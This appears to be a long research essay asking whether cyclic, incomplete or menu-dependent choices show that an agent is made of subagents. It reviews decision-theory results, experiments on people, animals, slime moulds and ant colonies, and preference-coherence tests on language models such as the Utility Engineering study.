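Readers of Wentworth's work on the forum LessWrong have argued about whether his committees describe an agent's behaviour or its internal structure. One reader worried that his theorem about vetoes proved too much, because people who say that the mind contains subagents usually mean something more substantial than that its preferences are incomplete and free of cycles. Another worked through some examples and concluded that, without the requirement of unanimity, subagents could reproduce any pattern of preferences, so a claim that an agent has subagents must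 be about its internal dynamics.

Wentworth agreed that unanimity mattered more than the subagents themselves, but he denied that the theorem was empty. He argued that avoiding cycles is a severe constraint, since most imaginable patterns of preference contain them. He compared it to the requirement that moving a charge between two points in an electric field take the same energy by every route, which most imaginable fields don't meet.

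Wentworth also conjectured that an organism rarely evolves to behave like a committee without being built like one. His reason was that evolution proceeds by small changes. If an organism is a committee with vetoes, changing one member leaves it a committee, and it still won't waste resources by going round in cycles. With some other design, most changes would disrupt whatever had prevented cycles.

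The conjecture assumes that a change to one member leaves that member with consistent preferences. It also doesn't account for an agent that values options on a single scale but ignores small differences. Changing that agent's threshold, or the value it places on an option, can't give it a cycle of preferences either. Evolution should therefore be able to improve such an agent as easily as it can improve a committee.

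In a later discussion, one reader took Wentworth to mean only that vetoes could model such agents, not that the agents consisted of separate parts. Another replied that even a good model can mislead. For example, an agent with no preference between A and B might be offered B plus a dollar in exchange for A, and then A plus a dollar in exchange for B. If the agent were a committee whose members ranked A and B oppositely, it would veto both swaps and miss a gain of two dollars. If it lacked the information to compare A and B, it might accept both. Modeling the agent as a committee reproduces the missing preference in either case, but gives the wrong prediction about trades in the second.

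### Copying a committee

An agent can also learn to act like a committee by imitation. Suppose three voters choose by majority between every pair of 10 options, and somebody trains a single network to give the same 45 answers. The network will reproduce all of the committee's cycles, but it doesn't have to contain voters, because it could store an answer for each pair. Since the committee and the network give identical answers, seeing only these choices can't change the odds that they came from one rather than the other.

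However, the copy might still contain voters. With 10 options, storing the 45 answers takes 45 bits and storing three rankings takes about 65, so the table of answers is smaller. With 100 options, the table takes 4,950 bits, but three rankings take about 1,574. A network that had to store the committee's choices compactly would then be more likely to learn the rankings, or some other short rule that gives the same answers.

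The trainer could test whether the network had only memorised a table of answers by leaving some pairs out of the training. A network with only a table would have to guess on those pairs, while one that had learned the three rankings would usually get them right. Success would show that the network had found a rule, but the rule might not involve voting. A network that weighed the differences between the options, counting large ones only slightly more than small ones, could do nearly as well.

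This explanation matters especially for language models, which learn from text that people wrote. They might pick up people's inconsistent patterns of choice without picking up whatever causes those patterns in people.

### One cycle or three

Even without a copy, a single cycle is poor evidence for a committee. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18. An agent that flips a coin for each pair has eight equally likely patterns of choice, and two of them are cycles, so the probability is 1/4. Observing one cycle therefore favours the coin-flipper by 4.5 to 1.

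Repeating the choices changes this. The committee's rankings stay the same, so if it cycles once, it will do so in the same direction every time. The coin-flipper has to get the same result by luck, with a probability of 1/8 for each further run:

| Runs, all with the same cycle | Probability for three voters | Probability for a coin-flipper | Which the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/18 | 1/4 | Coin-flipper, 4.5 to 1 |
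| 2 | 1/18 | 1/32 | Voters, 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/18 | 1/256 | Voters, 14 to 1 |
| 4 | 1/18 | 1/2,048 | Voters, 114 to 1 |

However, if coin-flipping initially seemed ten times as likely as a committee, three runs would make the committee only 1.4 times as likely as coin-flipping.

A noisy agent may have a fixed ranking and make occasional mistakes rather than choose at random. If it ranks x, y, z in that order and makes a mistake in 10% of its choices, it has a 9% chance of producing a cycle in one run, but only about a 0.05% chance of producing the same cycle in all three of three runs. Seeing the same cycle in three runs would favour the committee over this agent by about 100 to 1.

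The calculation assumes that the observer picked the three options in advance. There are 4,060 ways to pick three options from 30. If a coin-flipper chose between every pair of the 30 in three separate runs, about 16 of these trios would show the same cycle in every run, so an observer who searched for repeated cycles would find some even in random choices. Three random voters would produce about 226 such trios.

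Repetition also works differently for a network. If the experimenter removes all randomness from its output, it gives identical answers to identical questions, so a hundred reruns contain no more information than one. The experimenter has to vary something between runs that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. If the cycle then disappears, it may have been a framing effect.

Runs after the first do not change the odds between a committee and some rival explanations. A chooser who ignores small differences produces the same cycle every time with the options in Tversky's example. So does a person who fears regret when she faces the three colour gambles, and so does a network that has memorised a committee's answers.

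### Counting preferences when some choices are errors

An observer can't always repeat a choice under controlled conditions, and often has only a collection of inconsistent choices, some of which may be mistakes. The method of Kalai and colleagues has to explain every choice, so it treats every mistake as evidence for another preference. An agent with a single preference and a small error rate could seem to have many preferences.

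Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes a compromise. She assumes that some context, which the observer can't see, determines which of the agent's preferences applies to each choice, and that the agent then picks the best option except for occasional errors. The observer chooses the number of preferences k that minimises

k + λεₖ

where εₖ is the smallest number of choices that k preferences leave unexplained. The weight λ sets a price for each preference. Adding one is worthwhile only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors.

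Liang illustrates the method with a study by Crawford and Pendakur of 500 Danish households that bought up to six kinds of milk. Here the "agent" is a population, and the preferences belong to different types of household:

| Number of preferences | Households left unexplained | Households explained by the last preference added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
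| 5 | 0 | 8 |

Five preferences explain all the choices, but the fifth accounts for only eight households. Liang recommends setting the penalty for each added preference at slightly more than the number of errors the observer expects. If the error rate is thought to be at most 2%, the penalty is 10 households, and the method keeps four preferences. At 5%, the penalty is 25 households, and the method keeps only three. The number of preferences it finds therefore depends on an error rate that the observer has to estimate separately.

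She proves that with enough data the method almost always finds the right number of preferences, provided that errors are rare and the preferences are few and often lead to different choices. We can represent each choice as a dot and colour the dots so that a single preference could explain all the dots of one colour. The number of colours needed is the number of preferences. If the true preferences often conflict, removing a few dots won't reduce the number of colours needed. And since errors are rare, a colour used only for errors will have too few dots to justify adding it.

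The conditions get stricter as the number of preferences grows. Even if the preferences conflict as often as possible, the theorem allows an estimated error rate of up to about 27% for two preferences, but less than 10% for six.

Finding the number of preferences is easier than finding the preferences themselves. Liang proves that no set of three or more can be recovered from choices alone, even without errors. For instance, consider two agents with three rankings each:

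- x, y, z; y, x, z; and z, x, y
- x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, y, x

Either agent might pick any option from any menu, depending on which ranking applies, so no record of choices could distinguish them. An observer can recover two rankings only if the favourite of each is the other's least favourite. Liang therefore suggests trying to recover the set of choices that the preferences allow. She penalises each additional choice the preferences would permit instead of each preference, because a penalty on the number of preferences alone favours preferences that would permit almost anything.

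A penalty for complexity works in Liang's setting but not in Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Liang assumes that the agent usually picks what it prefers. This assumption excludes the absurd planners, so the simplest remaining explanation has a chance of being right.

Her other assumption, that one preference decides each choice, is just as important. Suppose three voters produce a cycle and an observer records many choices from each pair. One ranking can explain two-thirds of the choices, and a second can explain the rest. Unless the observer expects an error rate of a third or more, Liang's method will report two preferences instead of three, and more data won't correct the error. The method counts preferences accurately if context selects one at a time, but it can't test whether the choices come from a vote.

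### Limiting the number of parts

Limiting the number of parts makes monotonic rules testable, as it does with majority voting. Green and Hojman show that when there are three options, an agent with only two preferences can't choose in a cycle or pick its third choice from the full menu. The only inconsistency it can show is picking its second choice from that menu.

In their example, a person divides a dollar with someone else. She can keep all of it, keep 75 cents, or split it equally. When offered two options, she always takes the more selfish one, but when offered all three, she keeps 75 cents. Suppose her selfish ranking has a weight of 0.6 and her generous ranking 0.4, and that on the full menu first place is worth 1 point, second place 0.7, and third place 0. Keeping everything then scores 0.6, an equal split 0.4, and keeping 75 cents 0.7. If her choices from pairs formed a cycle,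 no monotonic rule with two rankings could explain them.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, apply the same limit to agents that assign each menu to one of two preferences, its "owner". When the choices from two menus violate IIA, no single preference could produce both, so the menus must have different owners. If three menus all conflict with each other, two preferences can't explain the agent's choices.

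The observer can go further by specifying how the decision-maker changes from menu to menu. In one of Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's models, a child decides on small menus and a parent on large ones, and once the parent is deciding, adding options never returns the decision to the child. They prove that a choice function fits this model exactly when its choices conflict at most once along any sequence of growing menus. The diner who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs appear would fit the model, unless he went back to chicken when the restaurant added snails as well.

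Even with a limit, the observer can infer the wrong structure. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi describe an agent that makes a shortlist. It crosses out x if d or e is available, crosses out y if d is available, and then picks the first remaining option in the order x, y, z, d, e. It picks x from x, y and z. When e is added it picks y, and when d is added too it picks z. Any two of these choices conflict, so a model with owners needs at least three owners, although the agent uses the same two-step procedure throughout.

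### Other evidence that separates the explanations

Repeated choices can reveal how often an agent picks each option, which is more informative than a single choice. Suppose an agent picks A and B equally often, and the experimenter adds B′, an exact copy of B. If the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to its strength, as in a model by the psychologist Duncan Luce, A's share falls from a half to a third. If the agent instead picks a feature at random and eliminates options without it, A keeps its half, and B and B′ split the other half. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) applies this test to a commercial AI model, presenting the options in every possible order to control for position.

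Testing noisy choices for every possible menu effect is impractical. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) explains that choices can violate IIA in a vast number of ways across all menus, many of them statistically very close to consistent choice, so a general test needs an immense amount of data. An observer who tests only a few chosen menus needs far less data, but must know in advance which menus would distinguish the explanations.

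The strength of a preference can reveal an agent's structure even when its choices are consistent. If an agent judges options on a single scale, the strengths must add up: its preference for x over z is as strong as its preference for x over y and its preference for y over z combined. The flat-buyer who raises each difference to the power p breaks this rule. At p = ½ she still ranks the flats x, y, z, and the strengths of her preferences are:

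- x over y: √6 − √2 + √1 = 2.0
- y over z: √2 + √1 − √2 = 1.0
- x over z: √8 − √1 − √1 = 0.8

The last figure should be 3.0 if she scored each flat separately. An observer could estimate the strengths by asking how much extra rent she would pay for the flat she prefers, though this works only if she treats rent separately from the other attributes.

Response times might also help. Someone who compares options on a single scale may hesitate when the totals are close, while a committee may hesitate when its members disagree. The experimenter could test this with two pairs of flats that have the same difference in total score. In the first pair, one flat is better in every respect, and in the second, each flat is better in some respects. A longer delay on the second pair would be some evidence for a committee, but someone using a single scale might also take longer to add up conflicting scores.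 For most neural networks, the delay would be little evidence either way, because they perform about the same amount of computation for each word they produce.

Interventions inside the agent can separate explanations that choices can't. These agents all have the same cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x:

| Agent | Intervention | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Condorcet voters | Remove the voter who ranks x, y, z | z still beats x, and the other two pairs become ties |
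| Chooser who ignores small differences | Remove the dimension she considers first | She ranks x, y, z, with no cycle |
| Network with a stored answer for each pair | Erase the answer for x and y | Only the choice between x and y changes |

The experimenter has to know which part of the agent to remove before carrying out any of these interventions. Removing an arbitrary part of a network might change its choices just by damaging it. The predictions are useful because they specify which choices should change and which should stay the same, a pattern that general damage would be unlikely to produce.

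## Experiments on people, animals and insect colonies

Experimenters can rarely remove one part of a person's mind to see which choices change, so most of their evidence comes from the choices themselves. They have studied cycles the most, and the best-known early experiment on them looks at first like a clear case of majority voting.

### Marriage partners

May asked 62 college students to choose between three possible marriage partners, two at a time:

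| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A student who always chose the partner better in two of the three respects would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Seventeen students made these choices, and none had the opposite cycle.

Their agreement on a direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because a student had to prefer z to y to show the opposite cycle, and only five of the 62 did. 39 students preferred x to y, 57 preferred y to z, and 33 preferred z to x. If everyone had answered each question at random in those proportions, about 19 students would have had the cycle that May found, and about one the opposite cycle. He asked each question only once, so he couldn't distinguish students who voted by attribute from students who hadn't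 made up their minds.

### Gambles with two attributes

Tversky repeated his questions many times. He used five gambles, labelled a to e, each with a single prize. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each step from a to e raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, but the higher chance of winning when they were far apart.

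He began with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who had mostly chosen this way in a preliminary session. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all. The more frequent choices of six of the eight formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction. The first student, for example, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85% of the time.

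Because of the screening, the experiment can't show how common such cycles are, and Tversky said he was not asking whether human preferences are transitive in general. Some later writers have drawn broader conclusions from it. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, cites it as evidence that this behaviour is common.

If the cycles are real, they are evidence against majority voting by attribute. The gambles differ only in payoff and probability of winning, and a majority vote between two attributes can't produce a cycle. Adding expected value as a third attribute wouldn't help, because the gamble with the higher probability also has the higher expected value, so those two attributes would outvote payoff every time. One student's account of his choices fits a threshold rule much better. He said he took the higher payoff when the difference between the gambles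 was small and the higher probability when it was big. He didn't think this would make his choices intransitive, but he wasn't sure.

In a second experiment with a similar design, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The applicant with the higher intellectual score always had lower scores on the other two, so voting by attribute would always have favoured the applicant with the lower intellectual score and never produced a cycle. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a difference in intellectual score had to be before it affected each student's choices, and built new profiles around that threshold. About 31% of the trios of applicants then produced intransitive choices. The threshold rule predicted 30%, while a model in which only noise caused intransitive choices predicted 20%. However,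 the instructions told the students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to suggesting the threshold rule.

Another result fits the threshold rule less well. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles and counted how many met his screening criterion for a cycle. With the original gambles, 13 did. When he doubled the gaps in probability, only six did, as the threshold rule predicts. But when he kept the original probabilities and cut the gaps between prizes from 25 cents to 10, the number also fell to eight. Someone who ignores small differences in probability and then takes the bigger prize shouldn't care how much bigger it is. With so few students, this fall may have been chance, but we would expect it if the students were weighing both differences.

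### Cycles on a second test

Subagents with fixed preferences should produce the same cycle months later. Tucker (1972), in *An Investigation of Intransitive Choice Behavior*, looked for such cycles by giving people five questionnaires on two occasions. On one questionnaire, people saw 15 statements about Vietnam in all 105 possible pairs and chose the statement in each pair that was closer to their own opinion. Only one person, on one questionnaire, had the same cycle both times. Tucker then tested whether cycles simply reflected inconsistent answering, and the results supported this explanation for three of the five questionnaires.

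The overall tendency to produce cycles is more stable. Hendel, in *Paired comparisons intransitivity*, gave school pupils a questionnaire about what mattered to them and repeated it two years later. The correlation between their two intransitivity scores was 0.34 for the 235 pupils who started in eighth grade and 0.44 for the 175 who started in tenth. These results are compatible with Tucker's. Some people may answer less carefully than others year after year, and so produce more cycles, but not the same ones each time.

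### One ranking at a time

A person's more frequent choices can also form a cycle even if her preferences are never cyclic. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives the example of a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever venue is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, and each gives a different ranking of the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her only goal is to walk less, but an observer might infer three subagents that take turns.

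The mixture model lets the ranking change between choices but limits how strong a cycle can be. The first student in the gambling experiment made 100 choices across the five pairs of options in his cycle, and 82 of them followed the cycle. The model allows up to 80 on average for a cycle of five options, so 82 is no reason to reject it.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the model on all of the eight students' choices, one student at a time. Six students had choice frequencies outside its limits, but only one was outside by a statistically significant amount. That student's choices followed the cycle 85 times out of 100. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already found in 1985 that the original statistical test was wrong, and that only one student had a significant cycle even in the more frequent choices. Few researchers noticed this correction, for which Regenwetter and colleagues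 found fewer than 25 citations in 20 years, compared with more than 600 for the original experiment.

They also ran the experiment again with 18 students and no screening. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five: an updated version of the original set, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, in both sets with cash prizes. That makes two violations in 54 tests, about as many as a 5% false-alarm rate alone could produce. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of violations in simulations with 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture could produce.

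Counting cycles would not have distinguished the student who violated the model from those who fitted it. That student had 29 cyclic trios in one set of gambles and 46 in the other, while others whose choices fitted the model perfectly had between 0 and 49. Someone who changes rankings between choices can produce many cycles without having a cyclic preference at any moment.

Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 datasets that pool many people's choices, including the marriage experiment. Only four significantly violated the mixture model. But pooled data are a weak test of what happens inside one person. In the marriage experiment, the support for the three preferences in the cycle adds up to 2.08, barely above the model's limit of 2, even though 17 students each had a complete cycle. The model can be right only if those students changed their rankings during the questionnaire.

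Birds provide stronger evidence against the mixture model. Thomas Waite's 2001 study recorded many choices from each of 12 hoarding gray jays, and Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations of the model in four of the birds. If every jay had followed the model, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four or more violations in only about one in 450 such experiments. But a violation doesn't prove that a jay has cyclic preferences, because the version of the model they tested also assumes that a jay's preferences have no ties or gaps.

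### The patterns behind the percentages

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that there is little evidence for the cycles in the gambling experiment, but objects to how Regenwetter and colleagues tested for them. Their test uses only the percentage of choices for each option in a pair, which can hide cycles completely. Suppose two people each go through a block of three choices 100 times:

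| Choices within a block | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

Both people choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time, so both pass the test, even though the first person's choices never form a cycle and the second's always do. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know which choices occurred together, and a larger sample wouldn't help without that information.

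Birnbaum prefers a model in which people have fixed preferences during a block but sometimes make errors. The observer asks each question twice within the block and uses the reversals to estimate the error rate. If a person makes an error with probability e each time, she will give different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option she prefers. Reversals in 18% of cases imply an error rate of 10%. The mixture model does not allow for errors, so if someone chooses an obviously worse gamble 10% of the time, the model implies that she preferred that gamble on those occasions.

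Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested hundreds of people on versions of the same gambles. In a condition with 327 participants and prizes 100 times as large, they estimated that only 1% had truly intransitive preferences among the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 participants who answered most consistently, 141 had the same transitive ranking and 17 had the exact reverse of it.

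The two sides also disagree about whether repeated choices are independent. In the experiment without screening, Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 students made more similar choices in repetitions that were closer together in time, which suggests that their preferences drifted. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), responding for Regenwetter's side in *Reply*, counted how often students switched choices between successive presentations of the same pair. The number of switches differed significantly from what independence predicts in only 17 of 540 tests, or about 3%.

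However, that test could easily miss a slow drift. Suppose a student's probability of choosing x over y rises steadily from 30% to 70% over 20 presentations. She should switch about 9.0 times on average, compared with 9.5 if the probability stays at 50%. The test would detect a problem only if the number of switches differed from the expected number by more than about four. Cha and colleagues also criticise two tests of independence that Birnbaum proposed in 2012, because their false-alarm rates are unknown and they gave different results for the same students on the other two sets of gambles.

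If preferences drift, an observer could easily count too many subagents. Birnbaum describes a person who multiplies each prize by a weight that depends on its probability. As one parameter in the weighting formula falls from 0.7 to 0.4, her ranking of the five gambles passes through at least two intermediate orders and ends up reversed. Her choices could look like those of several subagents with different rankings, even though she uses the same formula throughout.

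Drift may not explain everything. One of the 18 students made cyclic choices among four gambles in 12 of 20 repetitions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the student's preferences were transitive and the choices independent. But Birnbaum thinks the cycle may not be real, because there were five possible sets of four gambles in which a cycle could have appeared.

He also doubts that a threshold rule causes the few cycles that may exist. Under such a rule, if two gambles have the same chance of paying their larger prize, changing that chance shouldn't affect which one people choose. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered a gamble that paid either $4.25 or $3.25, and another that paid either $7.25 or $1.25. When the larger prize had a 5% chance, 95% of people took the first gamble. When it had a 95% chance, only 7% did. People therefore seem to combine probabilities with prizes. Birnbaum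 suggests that any cycles arise because two slightly different discs look the same to people, which would mean that they have a single goal but imperfect eyesight.

### Declining to choose

In the gambling experiments, people had to choose even when they had no preference. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*, instead let people pick a bet with known odds, pick a bet with unknown odds, or have a random device choose between the two. They repeated the offer with different known odds. Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at no more than one level of known odds, so she would have a reason to randomise at most once, but many participants randomised repeatedly.

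People might also randomise to protect themselves against unknown odds, but only some models of caution support this explanation. Suppose a cautious person judges a bet by its worst plausible odds. If the known odds are 40% and the unknown odds might be as low as 30%, a coin toss between the two bets has a worst case of 35%, so she should take the bet with known odds. Some other models of caution do allow a person to prefer the coin toss, so repeated randomising suggests incomplete preferences but doesn't prove them.

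Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* measured incomplete preferences more directly, by letting participants leave some gambles unranked. Participants ranked gambles for money, and their payment depended on the preferences that the experimenters estimated from their rankings. About 40% of participants left gambles unranked, though not often. These gaps were about as common when the odds were known as when they were not, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute them more to imprecise tastes than to imprecise beliefs. Participants were less consistent when they had to choose. On an indirect measure that took such inconsistencies into account, up to 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

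Imprecise tastes could come from subagents that disagree, or from a single scale on which small differences don't register. The share of people with gaps in their preferences doesn't favour either explanation. To rule out the single scale, an experimenter would have to find two pairs of gambles where a person can rank the gambles within each pair but can't rank either gamble in one pair against either gamble in the other.

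### A framing effect in the scanner

The best-known framing experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72% chose the first. Another 155 people chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

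Different people read the two versions, so the experiment didn't observe anyone changing their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen the certain result under the first wording and the gamble under the second. That pattern could come from two rules triggered by different wordings, or from one evaluator whose reference point changes. The two wordings may also convey different information. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and found that the effect disappeared when the numbers were stated to be exact. Someone who reads the problem that way has a good reason to choose differently, because "at least 200 saved" is better than "at least 400 dead".

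De Martino and colleagues (2006), in *Frames, Biases, and Rational Decision-Making in the Human Brain*, looked for the cause in the brain. They gave 20 people £50 at the start of each trial and scanned them while they decided whether to gamble with it. The alternative to gambling was described as either "keep £20" or "lose £30", both of which left them with £20. People gambled 43% of the time when the wording was "keep" and 62% when it was "lose".

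When people followed the frame, by refusing to gamble under "keep" or gambling under "lose", the scans showed more activity in the amygdala, which researchers associate with emotion. When they went against it, the scans showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with conflict and control. People with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex were less susceptible to framing. De Martino and colleagues concluded that an emotional system drives the bias, and that other regions can detect the conflict and correct the bias.

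This conclusion has the same weakness as an inference from choices. Emotion would activate the amygdala, but so would many other things. In *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion*, Li and colleagues (2017) scanned 143 people and compared their whole-brain activity with results from more than 8,000 earlier imaging studies. The activity most resembled that of a resting brain when people followed the frame, and that of a brain working on a task when they went against it. Li and colleagues concluded that people follow the frame when they are less mentally engaged, rather than when emotion overrides control.

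Their comparison is more informative because it matches the whole pattern of brain activity to the kinds of mental activity it resembles, instead of starting with one region and one explanation. It also reduces the need to posit two competing subagents. A person with a single way of evaluating gambles might rely on the wording when she puts in little effort and work out the amounts when she puts in more. Still, brain scans can't show that nothing else differs between the two cases.

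Damage to the amygdala provides a more direct test. Talmi and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, studied two patients with a rare disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Both still showed the framing effect, although they gambled more overall. If the effect came from a conflict in which the amygdala supplied the emotional side, losing the amygdala should have reduced or abolished it. The study had only two patients, and their disease may have affected other regions or given their brains time to adapt, but their choices are hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

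### Slime moulds and crowded circuits

Even an organism without a brain can show a menu effect. Latty and Beekman (2011), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, studied the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell that feeds by spreading towards food and avoids light. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were, so it had to trade food quality against darkness. Its pairwise preferences were transitive, but adding a third, poor-quality option made it more likely to choose one of the original two.

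Latty and Beekman infer from this menu effect that the slime mould judges each option by comparison with the others. The effect is much weaker evidence that the slime mould has separate goals. We could describe it as having one subagent for food and another for darkness, but that description would also fit an organism that added up fixed scores for food and darkness, and a third option wouldn't change that organism's preference between the other two.

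In animals with brains, one possible source of menu effects is normalisation. Neurons can fire only so fast, and many circuits adjust to this limit by dividing each signal by the total of the signals around it. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, apply the idea to value. In a simple version, the response to option i is

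Rᵢ = K × Vᵢ / (σ + V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ)

where Vᵢ is the value of the option, and K and σ are constants. Suppose that K is 100, σ is 10, and two options have values of 10 and 8. Their responses are 35.7 and 28.6. If a third option with a value of 6 appears, the responses fall to 29.4 and 23.5. The better option still has the stronger response, but the gap has shrunk from 7.1 to 5.9. If random noise with a standard deviation of 5 affects each response, the better of the original two has the stronger response 84% of the time without the third option and 80% with it.

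The circuit has a single set of values and doesn't switch between rules. This version of normalisation can make people worse at telling two options apart, but it can't reverse which of them they choose more often, so it can't explain the diner who switches from chicken to steak. A model that normalises each attribute separately might explain such a reversal.

Louie and colleagues reported that both monkeys and people became less able to choose the better of two options as the value of a third increased. Gluth and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in people in two preregistered experiments (*Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, 2020). They found that valuable third options attracted people's gaze, and proposed an explanation based on attention. Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that the data did support divisive normalisation.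 Neither the attention explanation nor the normalisation explanation requires an agent to have more than one goal.

### Ant colonies

Ant colonies are the opposite case, because they do consist of many decision-makers. When *Temnothorax* ants need a new home, scouts search for sites and lead nestmates to the ones they find. Scouts recruit faster to better sites, and once enough ants have gathered at one, the colony starts moving there. Observers can watch the individual ants, so they know the parts exist.

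Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, offered colonies two nest sites, each better than the other in some respect. They then added a third, less attractive site. Adding this kind of option often changes the preferences of individual animals, but it did not change the colonies' preference between the original two sites.

In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) found that adding an unattractive nest site changed the preferences of single ants but not those of whole colonies. An observer who took such menu effects as a sign of several decision-makers would therefore infer several in a single ant but not in a colony.

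Edwards and Pratt's explanation is that most ants in a colony visit only one site. They can't compare it with the others, so a poor third site doesn't affect how they judge it. The colony compares the sites through how quickly ants recruit to each one. A lone ant has to visit the sites and compare them herself, so the third site can influence her.

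## Choice tests on language models

A language model is in some ways easier to test than an ant colony or a student. An experimenter can erase its memory by starting a new conversation, ask it the same question a thousand times, and change only one word of the question. But these tests can go wrong in ways that tests on people rarely do, and some of the resulting artefacts look just like evidence of subagents or triggered rules.

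### A single ranking fits most forced choices

The best-known study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found few violations. It gave 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The study asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". It asked each question ten times with the options in each order and pooled the answers.

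They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of ½, the model picks the better one 84% of the time.

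Models that scored higher on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge gave more decisive answers, and their fitted utilities more accurately predicted choices left out of the fit. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%.

The fall in cycles may largely be another measure of the rise in decisiveness. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles in sampled choices, and a model that follows a fixed ranking with probability p in each choice will cycle in p(1 − p) of trios. That is 24% if it follows the ranking 60% of the time, but only 1% if it does so 99% of the time. The outcomes are also so different, such as a kayak and an asteroid, that subagents might mostly agree on how to rank them. Three subagents with random rankings would cycle in 5.6% of trios, so the low rate is evidence against a committee of that kind, but much weaker evidence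 against subagents that mostly agree.

Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. But it also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between real-world tasks instead of stating which outcome they preferred, and again found that more capable models were more coherent.

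A stricter test can give the opposite result. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility measured in dollars could reproduce models' numerical judgements, which requires both the amounts and their order to be consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of tests of this general kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

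### What a forced choice hides

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and used "always A" to express this. As evidence, they showed that the utilities fit better when they averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split.

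The same behaviour has at least two other explanations. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts an answer that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, so it would record a missing preference where Mazeika and colleagues record a tie. The model might also just tend to say "A" when a comparison is hard. Averaging over the two orders produces an even split in all three cases, so the better fit isn't evidence for indifference over the other two explanations.

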